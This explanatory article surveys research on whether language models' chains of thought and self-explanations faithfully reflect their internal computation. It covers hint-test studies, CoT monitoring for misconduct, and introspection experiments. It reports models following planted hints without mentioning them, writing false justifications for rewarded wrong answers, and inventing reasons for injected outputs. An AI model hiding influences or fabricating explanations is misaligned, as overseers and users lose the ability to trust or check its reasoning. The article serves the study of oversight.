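# Capable AI Models That Cannot Reliably Explain Their Reasoning: Costs to Trust, Oversight and Use

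## How AI models reason and what they show of it

A large language model is an AI system that learns patterns from huge quantities of text and answers questions by writing text. The strongest models now solve hard problems in mathematics, programming and science, and anyone can ask them how they arrived at a result. The reply usually reads well, but it may not describe what happened inside the model, because training can improve a model's answers without improving its explanations. This matters to people who rely on the answers, supervise the systems or are affected by a model's decisions.

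The gap appears even in a two-digit sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic examined how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, with components that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding a component for "the sum is near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table entry in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results point to 95.

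The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word. After it correctly answered 95, they asked how it had got there. The model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the activity behind the answer in that same conversation, they found the rough-size and last-digit components again.

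The details call for some caution because the tracing method studies a simplified stand-in for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did test the last-digit path in a task where the model had to supply the year of a journal citation. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" component with a "9 plus 9" one, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998, as the path implies. Other models may work differently, so the Haiku case is best read as one well-examined mismatch in one model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a comparable split in Llama-3.1-8B, whose addition circuit divides into parallel computations that determine the answer only when combined. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues for digit-by-digit processing, which is somewhat closer to school arithmetic, and treats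 the general question of how language models add as open.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how a model adds and how it says it adds to two different learning processes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the model may learn to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, such as those about carrying the 1, but that it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" directly, with no such hints.

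### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends those numbers through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, some layers move information between positions in the text and others transform the information at each position. Each trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This numerical activity is the model's internal computation, and most of it never turns into words. Haiku produced its answer of 95 this way, without writing out any steps.

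A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so developers train models to write out intermediate steps before answering harder problems. This text is called the chain of thought. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) compares it to a scratchpad, where the model writes down an intermediate result that then becomes input for the next step.

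The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and fluently and confidently explained how each line fit that wrong answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean, but its explanation was muddled. Just before choosing coffee, it said the pencil and the candle fit well, for a reason that should have counted against them.

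How much reasoning can a model do without writing anything down? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the question a mathematical form. They treat a network as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of the circuit is the length of its longest path, that is, the number of operations that must happen one after another however many others run at the same time. Adding up four numbers, for instance, has depth 2, since two pairs can be added at once and then the two results. The researchers next mark the points in the computation that a person could read, such as the written tokens, and look at the stretches in between:

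opaque serial depth = the maximum, over all readable points *u*, of Depth(*f*ᵤ)

Here *f*ᵤ is the function that computes *u* from earlier readable points, and Depth measures the shallowest circuit of manageable size that computes it. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so the team calculates upper bounds. For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens of text and *D* numbers per token, the bound grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so it rises directly with the number of layers but only slowly with the length of the text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 operations in the smallest model examined to 11,662 in the largest.

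These are upper limits set by the architecture, and a few thousand consecutive operations are enough for a lot of unwritten computation, including two-digit addition. Any computation that needs a longer sequence has to pass through written tokens at some point. The limit depends on the design. Recurrent-depth models, which pass the same input through some layers repeatedly, can do more computation before producing any text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applied a related measure to models with downloadable weights and found that it had grown slowly over recent years, mostly in step with the number of layers.

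The argument from depth supports a fairly modest conclusion. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, but that other relevant reasoning may never appear there. Reasoning is opaque if it affects the result but people cannot recover it from anything the model writes. A model can do a lot of opaque reasoning even when its chain of thought is long.

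### Training on the final answer

Models acquire their abilities in stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of mostly human writing. Developers then refine it, in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. For mathematics and code, an automatic check often supplies the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such an outcome reward in one line, for a problem *x* and a final answer *y*:

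R(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the verifier accepts *y* as correct, and 0 otherwise

The chain of thought does not occur in the formula.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually detailed account of training on this principle. The experimental model R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times. A rule-based check scored the final answers, and a second reward of equal weight required the reasoning to sit between two marker tags, regardless of its content. The procedure then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the correct answer, each of those four gets a score of about +1.7 and each of the other twelve about −0.6. A correct attempt gets the same +1.7 whether its reasoning was sound or included a faulty step.

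DeepSeek gave the model this freedom because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer. They were also hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese.

For the successor, R1, DeepSeek also aimed for readability. It began training with thousands of conversational examples and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. Rewarding English words makes a chain easier for an English speaker to read, but the reward does not depend on whether the chain is accurate.

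Developers still use reinforcement learning of this general kind to train frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn this way to produce a long internal chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise mistakes before responding.

Developers can also reward the reasoning itself. Process rewards score each intermediate step, which gives the model more frequent feedback, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the scoring is badly specified. Rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good response, are a newer variant. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some rubrics penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would let through. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that with existing rubrics,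 a model can raise its score with visible effort, such as rechecking its work, without improving the answer.

Such rewards may well produce better written arguments, but they grade text against a standard for good text and do not compare it with the network's internal computation. A mathematics teacher would give full marks to Haiku's account of carrying the 1, although the network did not add the numbers that way.

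Chains of thought are nonetheless mostly readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, which gives a model a strong habit of writing as people write. Reasoning training has so far shaped the chain less than pre-training has, but they expect that this could change if developers scale up reasoning training significantly. On that view, today's chains are readable partly because models learned from human prose, and training for correct answers does nothing in particular to keep them readable.

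### Four layers between the computation and the reader

People who discuss "the model's reasoning" often mean different things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four layers by their distance from the computation.

| Layer | What it contains | What can change on the way to it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The network's numerical activity and the causal paths through it | Nothing yet, but reading it takes specialised tools |
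| Raw chain of thought | The text the model writes before its answer | Steps that never became words are missing |
| Processed summary | A shortened or filtered version that a provider releases in place of the raw text | Hedging, backtracking and self-correction can disappear; false coherence and unsupported claims can enter |
| User-facing explanation | The account in a report or on a screen | Clarity, company policy or persuasiveness can take priority over accuracy |

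A summary of a model's reasoning can be accurate and still give readers too much confidence in the result. Suppose a model tries one method in its raw text, abandons it, expresses doubt about a second and then accepts it. A summary might report only that the model used the second method, leaving out the failed attempt and the doubt. Li and colleagues experimented only on internal activity and raw chains, so their account of later stages, such as summarization, is reasoned argument not yet supported by measurements.

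A layer also need not be based on the one before it. When Haiku answered in one word, there was no chain of thought to summarise, and the model wrote its explanation afterwards from scratch. An explanation may therefore be a condensed record of the model's earlier working or a new account of it, and readers can seldom tell which from the wording alone.

Li and colleagues also distinguish between the reasoning a person can see and what that person may conclude from it. Visibility means only that some reasoning is shown. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer, and testing it requires evidence beyond the text. Monitorability is how well a given overseer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what is visible. An overseer may spot a problem even when the visible reasoning is incomplete, and complete reasoning does not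 guarantee that they will.

### Three ways an explanation can fail

**The model may have no access to its own reasoning.** When someone asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the model generates the explanation in further forward passes, with the answer now part of the input. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this later computation uses the information that drove the decision. That information may exist in the network even if the model produces a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Whether models have such access is still an open question, which Eftekharizadeh's experiments do not settle.

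**Training may give the model no incentive to report its reasoning accurately.** In this case, the model can access the information, but no reward has ever depended on reporting it. A model trained for correct answers gains nothing by mentioning that it guessed correctly or dismissed a doubt. Rewards based on human approval could even discourage accurate reports, if people prefer a clean justification to a messy true one.

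These two failures look the same from the outside. Eftekharizadeh argues that an explanation that omits a known influence is equally compatible with a computation that never used the influence and one that used it without naming it. The Haiku exchange is also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues interpret it as the model lacking insight into its own method, which is plausible, but one wrong description cannot rule out that the information was available and training favoured the textbook reply. Better rewards might correct a model that can report its reasoning and does not, but for a model without access to its reasoning, the same rewards would probably produce more convincing invented explanations.

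**The reader may be unable to follow the report.** A chain of thought can be faithful and still be too long, too compressed or too technical to check. Legibility is the degree to which an intended reader can follow and check a text, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. A mathematician fluent in English and Chinese might have been able to follow R1-Zero's chains of thought, which mixed the two languages, but most of its users could not. Rewriting a chain for a wider audience makes it easier to follow but may remove steps that an expert would want to inspect.

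## Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Faithfulness usually means how closely an explanation matches the model's true reasoning process, a definition that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). More exactly, an explanation is faithful to the degree that the steps and influences it names played the part it gives them in producing the answer, and that it omits nothing that made a difference.

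Faithfulness is easily confused with correctness, plausibility or honesty. A correct explanation agrees with the facts of the subject, a plausible one convinces its reader, and an honest one reflects what the speaker has reason to believe. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was correct and plausible but unfaithful, because the model had not added that way. Whether it was also dishonest depends on whether the model had any access to its own method.

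An explanation can also be faithful and wrong. Suppose a model has to price three dozen eggs at 20 cents each. It writes that a dozen is ten, multiplies 30 by 20 cents and answers $6. If the false line about the dozen led to the $6 answer, the explanation is faithful, and a reader can use it to find the mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, deliberately produced errors of roughly this kind by altering one step in a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer and making the model continue from there. In some cases the model carried the altered step through to a wrong result.

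### The hint test

Nobody can yet read off a large model's whole computation and compare it with the text, so most researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The commonest method, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, plants an influence that the researchers control. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint:

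faithfulness rate = switched cases whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched cases

If 1,000 questions produce 200 switches, and 50 of the 200 chains mention the hint, the rate is 25%. The hint is the only difference between the two questions, so it presumably caused most of the switches. Some would have happened anyway, because a model may answer differently on a second attempt. Careful versions of the test try to correct for this.

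Later papers usually start from figures Anthropic published in April 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its stated reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. For a more troubling group of hints, including a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hints was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so the omissions were not made to save space.

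Anthropic's researchers noticed that the unfaithful chains of thought seldom helped the models reach their answers, and wondered whether a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also produce a more faithful one. To test this, they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, with rewards for correct answers. The rate at which the model mentioned the hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another. It then levelled off and never passed 28% on the first or 20% on the second, even with much more training.

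In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

Both models date from early 2025. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in 9,154 trials in December 2025. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When Mehta asked the models to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this only to 21.8%. But when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of the step-by-step trials.

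Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them, which is more than the evidence supports. The 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. The tag did not determine the answer, so it is hard to call that explanation unfaithful.

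The 99.4% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The model answers the follow-up with the original question still in the conversation, so it may find the hint only then, and Mehta grants that models might say yes just because someone asked. In the main experiment, models followed the hint without mentioning it in 382 cases, which are the ones that matter most. Mehta classified only 65 of these as admitting it later and the other 317 as denying it, but does not reconcile these denials with the near-universal yes. Perhaps in most of these cases the model acknowledged seeing the hint but denied that it had been influenced by it.

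To get models to report such influences, Mehta told them to check for hints and to state whether they would follow them. Mentions of hints rose to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% with a wider range of hints. But when the questions contained no hints, Mehta still counted reports of one in 68.2% of 220 trials. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%. It also raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%, perhaps because drawing attention to a hint makes a model more likely to use it.

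The size of these effects is uncertain. Mehta searched for words such as "hint", "tag" and "metadata" to detect mentions, without human checking, so a statement that no hints were found could have counted as a false report. Mehta also did not match questions across conditions, so harder questions could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the standard count of switched answers to test 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though answers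 are usually shorter than the reasoning and leave out a lot simply for that reason. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss influences acknowledged in the chain of thought.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Researchers inserted a made-up reason for leaving something out, such as a reason not to name Einstein, into models' chains of thought. The inserted reasoning affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose its influence.

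Even for a single model, the results vary widely. DeepSeek R1 mentioned influential hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's test and 59% of the time in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, which used a different set of hints. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the model 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so these hints did affect its reasoning.

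Some of the variation comes from how studies decide what counts as a mention. In a companion paper, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 switched cases: a keyword detector, a combination of keywords and language-model judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own. Their overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was barely above chance. A rate of 39% or 59% depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so small differences between models in separate papers are weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

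Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection. A network does many things in parallel, so any account of this in ordinary sentences has to compress and select. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. They tested this on three fairly small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Under the hint test, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful, and they then examined the same chains by other methods.

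One of these tests replaced the whole chain with three dots, and another adjusted the model's weights so that it "unlearned" a single step of the reasoning. Both checked whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains the researchers could examine by unlearning contained a step that affected the answer. Results for Gemma were much lower, and replacing the chain with dots changed the answer less than 20% of the time in many of the combinations tested. These tests are also easier to pass, because a chain passes the second one if any single step affects the answer, even when the text never mentions the main influence.

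Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* explanations would mention it. If *n* responses switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, then for each question

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma's score climbed to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. The researchers see this rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a truly unfaithful model should stay flat. But the measure rises for any model that mentions the hint now and then. If 16 out of 128 explanations mention it, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@16 is already about 90%. A user normally gets one explanation, and seven out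 of eight users of that model would get one without the hint.

Their last experiment is more persuasive. They used causal mediation analysis to separate the added hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. Even when a chain never mentioned the hint, it could carry part of the hint's influence on the answer. The hint had shifted the reasoning, which then shifted the answer, so the model had not simply picked the hinted option and then written unrelated text.

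*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that statements in a chain of thought usually help the model reach its answer, and that mentioning the hint may not. A chain that contributes to the answer can still mislead. Someone reading an argument for option C would want to know that it leaned towards C because of a remark about a professor. The 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* settles on the modest claim that missing hint words do not by themselves prove unfaithfulness, and the evidence supports this.

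### Rationalisation and computation

The main objection to the hint test is that it may examine the wrong kind of reasoning. Emmons and colleagues made this objection in 2025, and *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) summarises and extends their work. They distinguish two roles a chain of thought can play. In rationalisation, the text justifies an answer the model could have produced without it. In computation, the task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, so the text is part of how it gets the answer.

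If a hint simply names option C, a model can use it in a single forward pass, without working anything out. The reasoning it then writes need not reflect how it reached the answer, so tests with such hints mostly detect rationalisation. Anthropic listed this among the limits of its own study, noting that the tasks were not difficult enough to require a chain of thought.

Emmons and colleagues therefore compared simple hints with complex ones that the model had to decode. One complex hint in Dhoot's replication numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. The Gemini models that Emmons and colleagues tested often followed simple hints without mentioning them. With complex hints, the models chose the hinted option about as rarely as with no hint, and when they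 did use the hint, they worked through it openly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a larger test of the same idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so that a model could not succeed by guessing among four options, and kept only those that the model failed in all ten attempts. It then gave the model one of 131 hints, so a correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the hint. METR also measured how well each model could work out each hint without a chain of thought. Among 21,272 responses where working out the hint required a chain of thought, it found only three in which the model had plausibly neither shown its working nor mentioned the hint.

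That result depends on what METR counted as faithful. Under its relaxed definition, a chain passes if it either acknowledges the hint or contains every major step of the reasoning. METR gives the example of the hint "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A chain might falsely say that a dream told the model to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 to get 23, and it would still pass because it includes all the arithmetic. Under a strict definition that requires the model to acknowledge the hint, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex hints. METR's finding is good evidence that models show the working they need, but not that they accurately report where it came from. The working may be enough for someone checking for misconduct, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical purposes do not require faithfulness.

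METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the hints, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Such a prompt could also make a model more forthcoming.

Results from other kinds of tests fit this distinction. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged correct hints given as equations more than 80% of the time on two sets of mathematics problems, but acknowledged leaked answers only 1–3% of the time. A model that uses an equation has to work with it, and that working naturally appears in the text.

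Jia and Mu tested more directly whether the answer depends on the written steps, using the altered steps described earlier. On grade-school mathematics, the small model Gemma-2-9B carried the error into a wrong final answer only 3.9% of the time and usually reached the right result despite the false step. On harder multistep arithmetic with the same kind of numerical error, the rate was 64.5%. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model, but was weaker in a model trained specifically for reasoning, which resisted errors more generally. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps barely affect the answer on tasks a model finds easy and constrain it much more on hard ones.

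This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but the researchers made different things harder. Anthropic made the question harder and kept the hint trivial, so copying the hint became more attractive and no more difficult. Emmons and colleagues and METR made the hint itself harder to use. Whether a model mentions an influence seems to depend on whether the model needs written reasoning to use it, so a long chain of thought on a hard problem can still omit an easy shortcut.

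### Newer models and what remains open

Dhoot repeated the comparison on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 60 questions per model that the model could usually answer without help. Every model chose the wrong option suggested by a simple hint, without mentioning the hint, more often than it chose that option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for the two most open models and 38 points for GPT-5.5, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful on easy material. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

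Dhoot gives two possible explanations for the low figure for complex hints. Models may be unable to decode such hints without writing, or they may be less inclined to follow them. Dhoot measured how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode different types of hint by subtracting its accuracy when forced to answer at once from its accuracy with a chain. The share of followed hints that went unmentioned stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task, and had little or no relation to this need. If need were the whole explanation, models should often have failed to mention hints they could decode without writing.

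That is encouraging for now, but it weakens the argument from necessity. A model that cannot do a task without writing has to put some of its reasoning in the text. If a model writes out the steps when it doesn't need to, it probably does so because of its training, and different training could change that.

The tasks that require written reasoning also change as models improve. Most of the models in Dhoot's test needed a chain of thought to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. Changes in design could further reduce the need for written reasoning. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth. Such a model might decode a hint with no visible working where an earlier model has to write out the steps, so results from GPT-5.5 cannot establish how it would behave.

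*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that even when a model needs its chain of thought for a task, some of the relevant computation may not be written there. Some support for this comes from *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), which reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a planted hint as well as a language model that read the entire chain afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. One chain of thought can therefore contain early steps that the model needed and later ones that only justify the result.

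Researchers have begun to look for unfaithfulness in a model's computation, without planting hints. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's activity at each layer into words for every token in the chain of thought. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning starts to go astray, and report that the method also works on other datasets and model designs. It could detect influences that no experimenter thought to plant. But the classifier learns from chains already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so if the labellers confused false accounts with incomplete ones, it would reproduce that confusion.

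## Whether a model can know its own reasoning

The hint tests show that models often leave influences out of their explanations. They do not show whether a model that tried to explain itself accurately could have included those influences. That depends on its access to its own internal states, which is called introspection. An accurate self-report does not prove introspection. For example, a model that correctly says it is a transformer could have learned this in training without examining itself.

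To test whether a model has access to its own internal states or is just guessing well, researchers compare it with an outside observer that has the same information except for those states. Suppose a model predicts its own answers correctly 80% of the time. If another model that has studied a record of its past answers does equally well, the task requires no special access. If the other model is right only 60% of the time, the first may be using information that outsiders do not have.

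### What people know about their own choices

Psychologists have used the same test on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passersby were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

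In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average rate of the expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of the students could remember them.

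Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, without remembering how they made it. If so, outsiders should be able to give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other participants saw only a summary of the details and guessed how each would affect the ratings.

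For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the women's reports had little relation to the true effects, and the outsiders did no better. Even a very accurate report can therefore come from general knowledge, which is why Nisbett and Wilson counted a report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than an informed observer's.

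Their evidence has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledged. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics have also challenged the statistics in the job-application study. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article, objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, while introspection concerns the process of deciding.

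More recent work suggests that people know their own reasoning better than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. They used statistical models to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, and compared the estimates with the person's own report. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. For observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy, the average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films.

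These people passed the outsider test, but only 35% to 47% correctly reported the whole method they had used to turn the weights into a choice, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found that in 18% of cases the weights parents stated would have led to a different choice than the weights inferred from their decisions.

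The human studies show that a fluent, confident explanation is not evidence of access to one's own reasoning, since people can produce one without it. Nisbett and Wilson's theory also fits Haiku's account of its addition, since Haiku gave the explanation that would usually be right for a person. But the comparison with people cannot settle what models can do. A model has learned from far more human explanations than any person has heard, so it can guess well about itself, or be convincingly wrong, whether or not it has any access. Its internal mechanisms may also have little in common with whatever allowed Morris and colleagues' participants to beat the observers. Researchers can, however, record a model's internal activity, change part of it and run the same moment again, which psychologists cannot do with a person.

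### Models that predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied the outsider test to language models. They trained one model to predict how it would respond to a prompt without writing the response, and a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggested that it had information the second could not get from the records.

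The advantage may come from differences between the models rather than from introspection. Song and colleagues point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that two models with different training data or designs may differ in how well they can predict a given set of answers. They also note that Binder and colleagues' models needed training on the task before they showed strong signs of introspection.

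Even a real advantage in predicting its own answers might be little evidence that a model knows its own reasoning. If someone asks a model whether its answer would begin with a vowel, the model could work out the answer internally and check the first letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this simulation would use privileged access, but it need not involve any representation of the model's own states. A model could predict all its answers this way and still be unable to explain how it reached them.

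Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is closer to the study of home rentals. Plunkett's team trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge. But they may have been recalling facts about themselves stored during training rather than observing each decision as they made it.

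*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. But good performance did not carry over in any simple way between tasks or models, so a model that passes one test of self-knowledge may fail another.

### Planting a concept in the model's activity

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who was also first author of the study of Haiku's addition, tried a more direct approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He put a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activity after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*. He then added it to the activity *h* at a chosen layer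 while the model answered a question:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

Here *α* is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts", and asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. The word "bread" did not appear in the conversation, so an outsider could not have known the answer from the text.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In successful trials, the model reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

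The ability depended heavily on the conditions. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. He also warns that only the model's detection of a thought and its name for that thought can be checked. Further details, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be made up.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model made a mistake similar to the shoppers'. He forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model said the answer was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before the answer, it often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. The model was apparently consulting its earlier internal activity, which is a form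 of access, but the reason it gave was still false.

### Noticing a disturbance and knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two of the largest models with downloadable weights. Neither model falsely reported an injection in trials without one, of which there were 30 for Qwen3-235B and 50 for Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, counting only usable responses. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

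Of the 4,733 wrong names that Qwen gave, 3,542 were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it named the right concept far less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something odd without identifying it, and that a correct name comes mostly from the injection pushing the model towards that word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who respond to a real signal with an invented explanation.

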